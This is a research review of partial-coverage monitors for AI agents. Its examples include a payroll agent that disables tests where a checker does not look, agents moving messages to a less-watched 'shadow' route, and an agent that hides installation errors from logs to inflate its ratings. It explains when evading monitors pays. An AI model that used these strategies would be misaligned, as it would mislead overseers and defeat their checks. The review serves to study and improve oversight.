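# Partial-coverage monitors and whether optimized behavior moves to the parts they do not check

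## What it means to check only part of a behavior

A partial-coverage monitor is a checker whose verdict depends on only part of the behavior it has to judge. The checker may be a person, a set of automated tests, or an AI model that reads and scores another model's output. Tax offices and factory inspectors have long worked this way because they cannot check everything, and companies that run AI systems face the same limit. Once the verdict has consequences, unwanted behavior may disappear, but it may also move to the parts that are not checked, or stay where it is and change its appearance.

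An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task on its own by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program, and the agent takes 40 steps to read files, change code, run the program's tests and write a closing report. The full record of its messages, tool calls and results is its *transcript*. Reading transcripts costs money, so the company's checker reads only the last 10 steps. Sometimes the agent disables a failing test instead of repairing the fault behind it. The checker can catch this if it happens at step 35, but not if it happens at step 12, unless something in the last 10 steps reveals it.

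### Forms of incomplete coverage

The *coverage* of a step is the probability that the checker inspects it. If a checker always reads the last 10 of 40 steps, coverage is 1 for steps 31 to 40 and 0 for the rest. A checker that draws 10 of the 40 steps at random reads just as much, but coverage is 0.25 for every step, so there is no step where the agent can be sure misbehavior will go unchecked. A fixed window can also cover the start. One monitor in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cuts off a model's reasoning after the first quarter and tests whether the model has already settled on its final answer.

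Other monitors cover every step but only one channel. A language model's channels can include its tool calls, its final reply, and its *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer or act. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. The customer gets the same reply as after a proper refund, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply has no evidence of the skipped check. A log of actions records what a coding agent did but omits the chain of thought, which may contain a plan to get around the tests, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out.

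Truncation is another form of partial coverage. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that feeds a monitor may cut a transcript to fit. Designers also leave text out on purpose. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) compares five inputs for a judge that approves or rejects each tool call of a security-testing agent before the call runs. The smallest input contains a fixed set of rules and the proposed call. The next three add, in turn, the user's request, the earlier calls without their outputs, and summaries of those outputs. The largest is the whole transcript so far. Shorter inputs save money, and they also contain less text that an outside attacker or the agent itself could have written to mislead the judge. Some truncation is accidental. Jarmak mentions a judge that receives a shortened version of a code change without being told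 it was cut, and returns a verdict anyway.

A monitor's coverage may also be partial in effect if it receives everything but reads some of it badly. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and *Classifier Context Rot* reports that monitors miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts, especially in the middle.

A checker may also lack the material it needs to compare the behavior against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was given three retrieved passages and replied that they did not settle the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it, but flagged it once it had the passages too. A more capable judge may happen to know the missing fact, but it cannot draw a distinction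 from its input that the input does not contain.

### How a verdict turns into pressure

A monitor does not change an agent's behavior if nobody acts on its verdicts and the agent does not know it is being monitored. *Optimization pressure* begins when the verdicts affect which behavior persists.

The most direct way to optimize behavior is training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. Rewards can be very simple. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) train models on factual questions with a reward of 1 if a grader accepts the answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has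 a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance is above one half.

For the payroll agent, the company might give one point when the remaining tests pass and take it away when the checker raises an alarm. Disabling a test at step 35 then earns nothing, while disabling it at step 12 or making an honest repair earns the full point. Which of these two replaces the late offense depends largely on which one the policy finds more often, so partial coverage alone does not determine the outcome. The policy does not have to detect that a checker exists. Zhou and Tao, for instance, never gave their policies the monitor's score or identity as input. *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) describes a monitor that changes the reward as part of the environment that the agent optimizes against, rather than a passive measurement.

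Retrying can select for runs that evade the monitor, even without training. Jarmak notes that this happens when a user reruns the agent after each alarm, even if the model never receives the verdict. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 20 disable a test in the first 30 steps, another 20 disable one in the last 10, and 60 leave the tests alone. A checker that catches every late case but no early ones leaves 80 runs, 20 of which contain an early case. Early cases have risen from 20% of all runs to 25% of accepted runs, although the agent has not changed. (If early and late cases had occurred independently, the figure would have stayed at 20%.) The user is still better off, because the share of runs with any disabled test has fallen from 40% to 25%. Retrying can only select from what the agent already does, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common.

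*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* is about how much this difference matters. Its example is a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, one in ten of which yields an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who discards each failing model and tries another random idea ends up with an aligned model half the time. The developer could instead use the test as a penalty during training. If every misaligned model that fails is a tiny adjustment away from an equally misaligned one that passes, training will probably find the adjustment, and the chance of an aligned model will stay near 10%.

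The example's result depends on its numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding and retrying yields an aligned model only about 2% of the time, as the essay's author concedes. One reader objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less. Real developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so their iteration falls somewhere between blind retrying and training. Jarmak describes a release process that promotes the prompts with the lowest alarm rate, and a team that, without necessarily intending evasion, keeps rewriting prompts and filters until the recognizable warnings stop.

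Finally, an agent may know the rule and plan around it within a single run. If the instructions mention that a reviewer reads the last 10 steps, the agent can do the questionable work before those steps. Knowing about a check can also affect agents in stranger ways. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents who heard that a human auditor reviewed their chat posted twice as much about their own tasks instead of following the channel's rule, perhaps because they saw the auditor as an audience.

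### Five outcomes and one readout

*Suppression* means the unwanted behavior becomes less common everywhere, including in the unchecked part. The payroll agent learns to repair faults at step 12 as well as at step 35. *Relocation* means the behavior becomes less common in the checked part and more common in the unchecked part. The agent disables its tests before step 31. *Disguise in place* means the behavior stays in the last 10 steps, but the monitor no longer flags it as unwanted. The agent might change a test's expected result and add a comment about new payroll rules, which makes the test as useless as switching it off would.

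*Neglect* concerns wanted qualities that the checker does not credit. If the checker gives credit for a clear closing report, the agent may put its effort into the report and read fewer files before it starts editing. Something similar can happen without training. Kumar and colleagues found that when systems revised their answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the key material, they ended with lower scores than they started with on two of three tests.

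*Spillover* is a change in the unchecked part of a behavior, for better or worse, caused by pressure on the checked part. Penalizing an agent for disabling tests at step 35 might teach it to leave all tests alone, even an early one that is wrong and needs correcting. Yue and Vance describe a model that refused 98% of new questions about capitals of former states because a grader had rejected eleven correct answers about such capitals during training. Suppression under partial coverage also results from spillover, in this case favorable, because the early steps never came under direct pressure.

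The categories overlap, and they leave out the simple case where the behavior becomes less common in the part that is checked and stays the same elsewhere. The table illustrates all of these cases with invented numbers, starting from the 100 runs above and counting the runs with a disabled test. It assumes that the checker catches every undisguised instance in the part it checks.

| What happens | Steps 1–30 | Steps 31–40 | Alarms | Other change |
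|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pressure | 20 | 20 | 20 | none |
| Suppression | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Relocation | 38 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Disguise in place | 20 | 20 | 2 | late cases look harmless |
| Neglect | 20 | 2 | 2 | agent reads fewer files first |
| Harmful spillover | 2 | 2 | 2 | agent leaves wrong tests uncorrected |
| Fall only where checked | 20 | 2 | 2 | none |

The alarm count is the *monitor readout*, the score or alarm rate that the monitor outputs, and after the pressure it is 2 in every row. In the relocation row this is unavoidable if the last 10 steps come out the same as in an honest run. Mohammadi explains for the refund example that a judge must treat a faulty run and a clean one alike if it gets identical input from both, however good the judge is. With disguise, the evidence is still in the window, so a better checker might find it. Real readouts can be just as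 uninformative. Zhou and Tao report the same near-zero score for training runs with little cheating and for runs that were almost entirely cheating.

### What counts as evidence of relocation

Behavior has relocated if it rose in the unchecked part because of the monitor. To support this claim, researchers need an *independent check*, a measurement of the unchecked part that plays no role in the optimization. They also need to compare the result with the same agent's behavior under no monitor or under different coverage. If the independent check finds 38 early cases in 100 runs, but there is no comparison, the agent might have behaved that way already.

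The share of misbehavior in the unchecked part can rise even when misbehavior there has not increased. In the last row of the table, 20 of the 22 remaining cases (91%) are early ones, up from half at the start, but the agent disables no more tests in the early steps than it did before. The share rose because there were fewer cases in the later steps, so the rate per run is the better figure for detecting migration.

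Liu and Xia's design is a good model for such a test. Two small learning agents, a sender and a receiver, develop a code, and the sender can use a public route or a "shadow" route that carries a higher penalty and loses more messages. Every version of the experiment starts with the same 2,000 training updates without a monitor, then continues with no monitor, with a monitor that inspects mostly the public route, or with one that can inspect both routes equally. The researchers measure traffic on both routes and shuffle the messages to see whether the receiver still relies on them. If shadow traffic rises under partial coverage and drops back under equal coverage, the gap in coverage explains the move. The equal-coverage version also reveals what Liu and Xia call visibility without control, in which the monitor covers everything and the agents keep communicating. A single run of each version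 would not be enough because training is noisy, so Liu and Xia used 20 random starting points and then repeated the experiment with 20 more.

The independent check stays independent only if developers don't use it to train or select agents. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to the essay on misalignment detectors, argues that what developers leave out of training determines their ability to measure alignment. If the payroll company audits all 40 steps of a few runs and then starts to discard agents that fail the audit, the audit becomes a second monitor. Independent checks can also miss failures. In programming tasks, these checks are often *held-out tests*, which the agent cannot optimize against, but Zhou and Tao acknowledge that a program with enough memorized answers could pass them without solving the problem.

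Few kinds of evidence meet all of these conditions. Formal models allow exact comparisons between coverage schemes and can show when an agent benefits from moving its behavior, but only for agents that fit the assumptions. Field data from regulation, tax, schools and policing involve real stakes. A change in inspection rules can supply the comparison, but records of what inspectors did not see are harder to get. Training experiments with language models can include both the comparison and the independent check, though usually on small models and artificial tasks. Studies of coding agents can use held-out tests, but an agent may fail those because of ordinary inability rather than pressure to pass the visible tests. To tell the difference, researchers also need to know how the agent performs without that pressure. Measurements of monitors on long transcripts can locate gaps in coverage, but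 finding out whether behavior moves into those gaps takes an experiment in which something optimizes against the monitor.

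## Theory: optimizing a score that sees only part of what matters

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, some harder for the employer to measure than others. If the employer pays a bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure, the worker shifts effort to them from the others. This can explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A fixed wage helps only if the worker puts some care into the unmeasured tasks without a bonus.

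Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. In their model, the agent follows partly the score and partly the company's real goals. Suppose the payroll company cares equally about a clear closing report and a careful reading of the files, but its checker credits only the report. The agent has ten units of effort, and the quality of each task is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit adds less. The best split for the company is five and five. If the score and the company's goals each count for half, the report has a weight of 1 and the reading a weight of ½, so the agent puts eight units into the report and two into the reading. If only the score counts, the agent puts all ten into the report.

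Wang and Huang prove that an agent neglects the uncredited qualities in this way whenever the score has any influence on it. Their proof assumes that the score omits some qualities altogether, so it doesn't cover every finite evaluation, although they present it as if it did. They also argue that one overall score is the worst case because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but a single number can depend on every quality. If it weighted the report and the reading as the company does, the agent would choose five and five. In the model, the agent neglects qualities because the score omits them, as a partial-coverage monitor also does.

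Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and a pair of tools can add another, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who write three checks per tool would then cover 55% of the qualities with 10 tools and 6% with 100. These percentages don't reflect how much each quality matters, so the damage could grow much more slowly than the number of unchecked qualities. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring the unchecked qualities, but they have not run that experiment.

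### How bad neglect can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete score does unlimited harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A robot changes the world to maximize a *proxy*, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, or lowest possible value. The robot continues until the proxy reaches its highest possible value or gets arbitrarily close to it.

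If this process converges, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

Optimizing a score that omits part of what matters may or may not be disastrous. Take two attributes, a and b, that share ten units of resources, so that a + b = 10, and let true utility be ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, so the best split is five and five. Utility falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero, and a robot whose proxy is a alone will drive b toward zero.

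| a | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the world starts at a = 2, improving the proxy score also benefits the person at first. By a = 8 the person has lost everything gained since the start, and beyond that the losses grow without limit while the score keeps improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition for this pattern. For every level of utility, however low, the feasible states (those within the resource limits) with at least that much utility must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that a state cannot move without limit in any direction and remain both feasible and that good. If the condition holds and the minimum value of an ignored attribute is low enough, maximizing any such proxy eventually lowers utility to any chosen level. If the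 condition fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. It is enough that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that the theorem predicts harm only if the floor is low enough, which it may not be. If b cannot fall below 3 in the example, the robot stops at a = 7 with a utility of 3.04, and the person is better off than at the start. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though a bad proxy can do plenty of damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

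Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It holds if some ignored attribute is currently above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then leads to a worse state than the current one. The example meets this condition with a floor of 1, because utility can't exceed 2.20 once b is 1, but not with a floor of 3. For a partial-coverage monitor, applying the condition means asking how bad the whole outcome would be if the checked part were perfect and the unchecked part were as bad as possible.

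These results show neglect of what the score omits, but not relocation, in which a monitor causes behavior to move to the parts it does not check. In the example, b falls because its resources are useful elsewhere, and no monitor has penalized any behavior. The theorem also compares the world before and after optimization, rather than optimization with and without a monitor. Suppose honest work in the payroll agent's first 30 steps is one of the attributes the score omits. The score omits it whether or not a checker reads the last 10 steps, so the predicted floor is the same in both cases.

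### Remedies, and a proxy that omits nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot hold the ignored attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This protects b, but the robot can improve little if the resources are already in use. It could raise a to 5 if it started from a = 2 and b = 5, but it could not raise a at all from a = 2 and b = 8.

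The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an ignored attribute only to raise the proxy. If the robot could destroy b for a tiny gain in a, the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The person builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. When a = 2 and b = 8, those rates are 1/2 for a and 1/8 for b, so the proxy should be a. When both attributes are 5, the rates are equal and the person stops. With some further assumptions about the shape of utility and resource use, combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state.

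Neth observes that this requires the person to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's weaker suggestion is to stop when things get worse overall and then look for a better proxy. That requires less information, but it still requires some measurement from outside the proxy, which an independent check would provide.

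A proxy that includes every attribute can also lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the range of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a given low utility if and only if a point on the frontier has a utility that low. In the ten-unit example, every split lies on the frontier. The proxy 999 ln a + ln b includes both attributes, but its maximum is at a = 9.99 and b = 0.01, the worst row of the table. The paper's own example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

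They also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In a continuous world, however small the tolerated error and however rarely the proxy may exceed it, they can construct a proxy that stays within those limits but peaks at the worst possible state, by adding a very thin spike there. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy isn't natural, and that they prove only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it. They take the results as a reason to limit optimization itself, for example with a *quantilizer*, a system that picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. For monitoring, this means a checker that reads the whole transcript can still steer the agent badly if it misjudges how much each thing matters.

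### When moving pays

A model of relocation needs a behavior that the agent can carry out in more than one place, and a penalty that it is more likely to incur in one place than in another. Liu and Xia supply both for their game with a public route and a "shadow" route. For each route r, they use five quantities:

- V_r is the value of using the route, before any costs.
- c_r is the direct cost of using it.
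- q_r is the monitor's coverage of that route.
- d_r is detection, the probability that an inspected message triggers the penalty.
- λ is the size of the penalty.

The expected penalty is λ q_r d_r, so the net value of route r is

V_r − c_r − λ q_r d_r.

Call the checked route p and the less checked route s. The agent does better on s if

V_s − c_s − λ q_s d_s > V_p − c_p − λ q_p d_p.

Collecting the values on the left and everything else on the right gives the condition for relocation:

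V_s − V_p > (c_s − c_p) + λ(q_s d_s − q_p d_p).

In Liu and Xia's game a correct answer earns 1. The public route is free and delivers 98% of messages, and the shadow route costs 0.08 and delivers 84%, so the values are roughly 0.98 and 0.84. Their fixed monitor inspects 90% of public messages and 5% of shadow messages, and each inspection triggers the penalty, which makes d equal to 1. The condition becomes −0.14 > 0.08 − 0.85λ, and moving pays once λ exceeds 0.22/0.85, or about 0.26. (The receiver can also guess one of four answers when a message gets lost. Counting those lucky guesses lowers the threshold to about 0.22.)

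With equal coverage, the penalty terms cancel and the condition becomes −0.14 > 0.08. This is false for every λ, so the agents never gain by moving. But the messages may still be worth sending. Liu and Xia's condition for suppression is that no route has a higher net value than the agents' best option without communicating. Suppose they can stay silent and guess, which has a net value of 0.25 on average. The table shows the net value of each option as the penalty rises.

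| Penalty λ | Route p, 90% coverage | Route s, 5% coverage | Route s, 90% coverage | Best choice, unequal coverage | Best choice, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | p | p |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 | p | p |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.04 | s | p |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.71 | −0.14 | s | silence |
| 11 | −8.92 | 0.21 | −9.14 | silence | silence |

Under equal coverage, a penalty just above 0.81 stops the messages. Under unequal coverage, any penalty between 0.26 and about 10 moves them to the shadow route. Above about 10, the expected penalty outweighs the gain from sending even at 5% coverage. Raising the penalty can therefore move the messages or stop them, depending on the range, although a penalty of 11 would also penalize each false alarm very heavily. Liu and Xia used a penalty of 0.8, well inside the range where the agents should switch to the shadow route,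 and in training they did.

The condition treats the two routes as substitutes, since each message needs only one of them, but unwanted behavior isn't always like that. If the payroll agent has one test that keeps failing, disabling it at step 12 removes any reason to disable it at step 35, so a penalty on late disabling may well cause the agent to do it earlier. If there are two such tests, one early and one late, disabling the first doesn't remove the reason to disable the second. A penalty on late disabling then reduces it and leaves early disabling unchanged. So before predicting relocation, one should ask whether misbehavior in the unchecked part would serve the same purpose.

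The same calculation applies to disguise, where an agent stays on the checked route and lowers d instead of moving to a route with a lower q. Suppose disguise lowers a message's value by 0.10 and reduces detection on the public route from 1 to 0.1. With λ at 0.8, the net value of a disguised public message is 0.98 − 0.10 − 0.07, or 0.81, which is higher than the 0.72 from moving. Equal coverage removes the reason to move but leaves disguise as attractive as before.

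### When the evaluator guesses at the missing part

Human evaluators often know that they have seen only part of a run, and they form beliefs about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model.

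Let G be the true total reward of a run, and G_obs the total that the evaluator expects after seeing the visible part. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. Averaged over all of a policy's runs, this gives

apparent performance = true performance + overestimation − underestimation.

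Training on the feedback maximizes apparent performance. If the resulting policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, then by the equation the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more, and *overjustification* when a policy performs worse than the best policy and the evaluator underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur in this case, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

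The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can change its command to discard error messages, so that the log shows no error if the installation fails. In one version, the total reward is 11 if everything works, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, −4 if CUDA fails and the log shows it, and −5 if CUDA fails and the agent hides it.

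If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure is valued at −4, so the agent scores higher by hiding it. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average and the evaluator values it at 3.5, while an attempt with hidden errors is worth 3.0 but the evaluator values it at 4.5. Half of the attempts fail under either policy, but hiding errors moves those failures from the log to the part that the evaluator does not see, so this has the form of relocation.

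An evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6 rates a silent log below a visible error, so training no longer rewards hiding failures. But this evaluator also gives a low rating to an agent that had good reason to stop. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a true reward of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that run at −4.4. The result is overjustification, in which training favors an open attempt even though it is worth −2.5 on average and its only advantage is proving that the agent hid nothing.

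In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library, with an installer that normally logs only errors. An empty log could mean that NumPy installed without errors or that the agent never tried to install it. For one set of values, the agent behaves wrongly whether the evaluator is suspicious or trusting. If the evaluator thinks success is less than 30% likely, the agent switches on a long log that nobody wants. Above 30%, it skips the installation and still gets credit for it.

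Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the results matched the theory almost everywhere. They also tried a correction that makes the learning algorithm account for what the evaluator could see and believe. It recovered the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The CUDA example remains difficult because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback cannot reveal how much the evaluator would value each kind of installation. The correction also requires the evaluator's exact beliefs, which the simulation provided but no developer has for real people.

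### What the models assume about agents

In the models, behavior can easily move to wherever it is rewarded most. Real behavior is often tied to a particular point in a task. For example, the payroll agent may not discover that a test fails until step 33, after the unchecked steps are over. Effort also cannot always be split between tasks. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can improve both a checked quality, such as accuracy, and an unchecked one, such as coherence. This reduces the neglect of the unchecked quality but does not eliminate it unless the two always go together.

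In language models this link can be strong, because the same network produces every part of the behavior and training on one part changes others. Yue and Vance's model, for instance, refused new questions about capitals even though it had nothing to gain from refusing them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the central question of alignment as whether a learner's success on the proxies it observes extends to proxies it has not observed, and proposes testing this with held-out proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the relocation condition don't include these effects, so they cannot predict when pressure on late steps will make early steps more honest.

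The assumption of unlimited optimization matters mainly for the incomplete-proxy theorem. The theorem describes where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there, and in the example the person is no worse off than at the start until *a* passes 8. Real training runs stop, and developers change their scores when they notice problems. A user who reruns an agent three times after an alarm optimizes far less than the theorem assumes. The relocation condition does not need this assumption because it only requires an agent to prefer the better of two options.

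The models assume that the monitor stays as good as it was, which may also be too optimistic for more capable agents. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that beyond some level of ability an agent gains more from making its work harder to evaluate than from doing better work. By contrast, they name formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification, as a case where checks could cover everything, though in practice they cover only what the specification mentions.

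Finally, the agent has to find the gap in the monitor's coverage. Liu and Xia built both routes into their game, and the sender kept trying each at random, so it didn't have to discover either one. Lang and colleagues' agents choose from a handful of commands, one of which hides errors. A coding agent has far more options, and training can't reinforce an option the agent never tries, however large its advantage. Finding the gap depends less on chance when the agent knows the monitor's rule and plans around it.

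## Theory: random samples and announced checks

An agent that knows a monitor's rule can plan around a fixed window, but not around a random draw that happens after it has finished. Auditors rely on this when they cannot read every invoice. Take a ledger with N invoices, K of them false, from which an auditor draws n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(N − K, n) of them contain no false invoice. The chance of drawing at least one false invoice is therefore

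1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n).

If an auditor checks a random sample of 50 out of 1,000 invoices, the chance of finding at least one false invoice is about 40% if ten are false and 5% if only one is. The chance reaches 95% only when 57 are false. A clean sample of 50 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 6% of the invoices are false, but very weak evidence that none are. If only one invoice is false, the auditor would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

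The positions of the false invoices don't appear in the formula, so the bookkeeper gains nothing by carefully choosing where to put them. But a bookkeeper who knows beforehand which 50 invoices the auditor will read can put all the false ones among the other 950, which reduces the chance of detection to zero.

If one invoice is false, no way of choosing 50 to read gives a better guarantee of catching it than a uniform draw. The coverages of the 1,000 invoices add up to 50, so they cannot all be above 5%. A bookkeeper who knows the coverages will falsify the invoice with the lowest, and uniform sampling raises that lowest coverage to the maximum possible, 5%.

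If the payroll company's checker drew its ten steps at random, it would have a 44% chance of seeing at least one of two disabled tests. It could instead read a quarter of the runs in full. Coverage would still be 25%, and the checker would have the context of each step, but two disabled tests in the same run would be no easier to catch than one.

### From detection to deterrence

A 5% chance of detection is poor if the aim is to find a false invoice, but it may be enough to stop the bookkeeper from writing one. If the false invoice brings a gain g, the auditor detects it with probability p and the penalty is F, cheating pays when

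g > pF.

At 5% coverage, the penalty must therefore be at least 20 times the gain to deter false invoices. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false invoices in the sample, the penalty must be at least 40 times the gain.

The penalty also has to grow with the number of offenses. Suppose the auditor imposes one fine of 20g however many false invoices the sample contains. A bookkeeper who falsifies all 1,000 is sure to pay the fine, but gains 1,000g. A separate fine for each false invoice in the sample avoids this problem, because every additional offense adds the same expected penalty.

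Uniform coverage is wasteful when some offenses bring much larger gains than others. Suppose ten of the invoices are worth €10,000 each and the other 990 are worth €100 each, a false invoice gains its full value, and the fine is €20,000 for each one found. With 5% coverage, the expected fine for a false invoice is €1,000, which deters small false invoices but not large ones. Deterring both with uniform coverage would take 500 readings. But the condition only requires each invoice's coverage to be g/F, which is 50% for the large invoices and 0.5% for the small ones, or about ten readings in total on average.

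The same condition applies to the payroll agent, which earns one point when the remaining tests pass and loses it after an alarm. Suppose that disabling a test always makes the rest pass, while an honest repair works 60% of the time. If the monitor checks 10 of the 40 steps at random, disabling a test earns 0.75 points on average and honest work earns 0.6, so disabling is the better choice at any step. Without an alarm, disabling earns 0.4 points more than honest work does on average. Since the chance of detection is a quarter, the penalty for an alarm would have to exceed 1.6 points to make honest work the better choice.

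### Random checks during training

With random checks, unlike with a fixed window, disabling a test earns the same average reward, 0.75 points, at every position, so training does not favor early steps over late ones. This assumes that the checker reads every position equally well. If it tends to miss what happens in the middle of a transcript, disabling a test there still earns a higher average reward.

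The drawback of random sampling is a weaker training signal. At 25% coverage, the average penalty for a disabled test is a quarter of what it would be at full coverage. Developers can compensate by making each penalty four times as large, but this adds noise. If a checker with full coverage subtracts one point for every disabled test, a checker with 25% coverage subtracts four points in one case out of four and nothing in the others. The average is still one point, with a standard deviation of 1.7. At 5% coverage, with a penalty of 20 points, the standard deviation is 4.4.

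Training has to estimate the average from a limited number of runs. At 25% coverage, it takes about 300 runs with a disabled test to reduce the standard error to a tenth of a point, and at 5% it takes about 1,900. With full coverage, a single run gives the exact figure. The difficulty is greatest for rare behavior. If the policy disables a test in 1% of its runs and coverage is 5%, only one run in 2,000 is penalized, and 19 out of 20 runs with a disabled test earn their full reward.

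The sample also has to be redrawn for each run. If developers pick ten random steps once and check the same ten in every run, those steps are still a fixed window, even though they are scattered, and training can shift behavior to the unchecked steps.

### When to announce where the checks are

Announcing where checks will be made sometimes works better than keeping it secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that the choice depends on how hard it is for people to comply. A limited number of checks, spread thinly and secretly, may be too weak to influence people who find it hard to comply. They respond only if the checks are concentrated in places they know about.

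Here is the speeding case with invented numbers. A road has 100 sections, the police can check ten of them, and a ticket costs €100. The police can keep the ten sections secret, name 50 sections and check ten of those, or name the exact ten they will check. The table shows how many sections a driver speeds on, depending on how much speeding on one section is worth to the driver.

| What the police announce | Chance of a check | Worth €5 | Worth €19 | Worth €95 |
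|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% on every section | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 sections, of which they check ten | 20% on those 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The exact ten sections | 100% on those ten | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Secrecy deters the first driver on every section, because the expected fine of €10 exceeds the gain of €5. It does not deter the other two drivers on any section. The second driver is deterred only by an expected fine above €19, which the police can produce on about half of the road. The third is deterred only by a near-certain fine, so the police do best to announce exactly where they are.

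If all drivers are of the first or third kind, keeping the ten sections secret is better than naming them unless more than 90% of drivers are of the third kind. So announcing checks makes sense for a monitor with little coverage only when very few people would respond to secret ones.

The same reasoning applies to exams, with studying in place of slowing down. If ten of 100 topics will come up and nobody knows which, students who learn easily may study all 100, while those who find each topic very hard may study none. Telling the struggling students which ten will come up gets them to learn those ten. Lazear therefore recommends exact requirements for students who find learning hard and a vaguer standard for more able ones. Critics of high-stakes tests worry that teachers and students will ignore whatever is not on the test, but this is a loss only for students who would otherwise have learned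 that material.

### Random crackdowns

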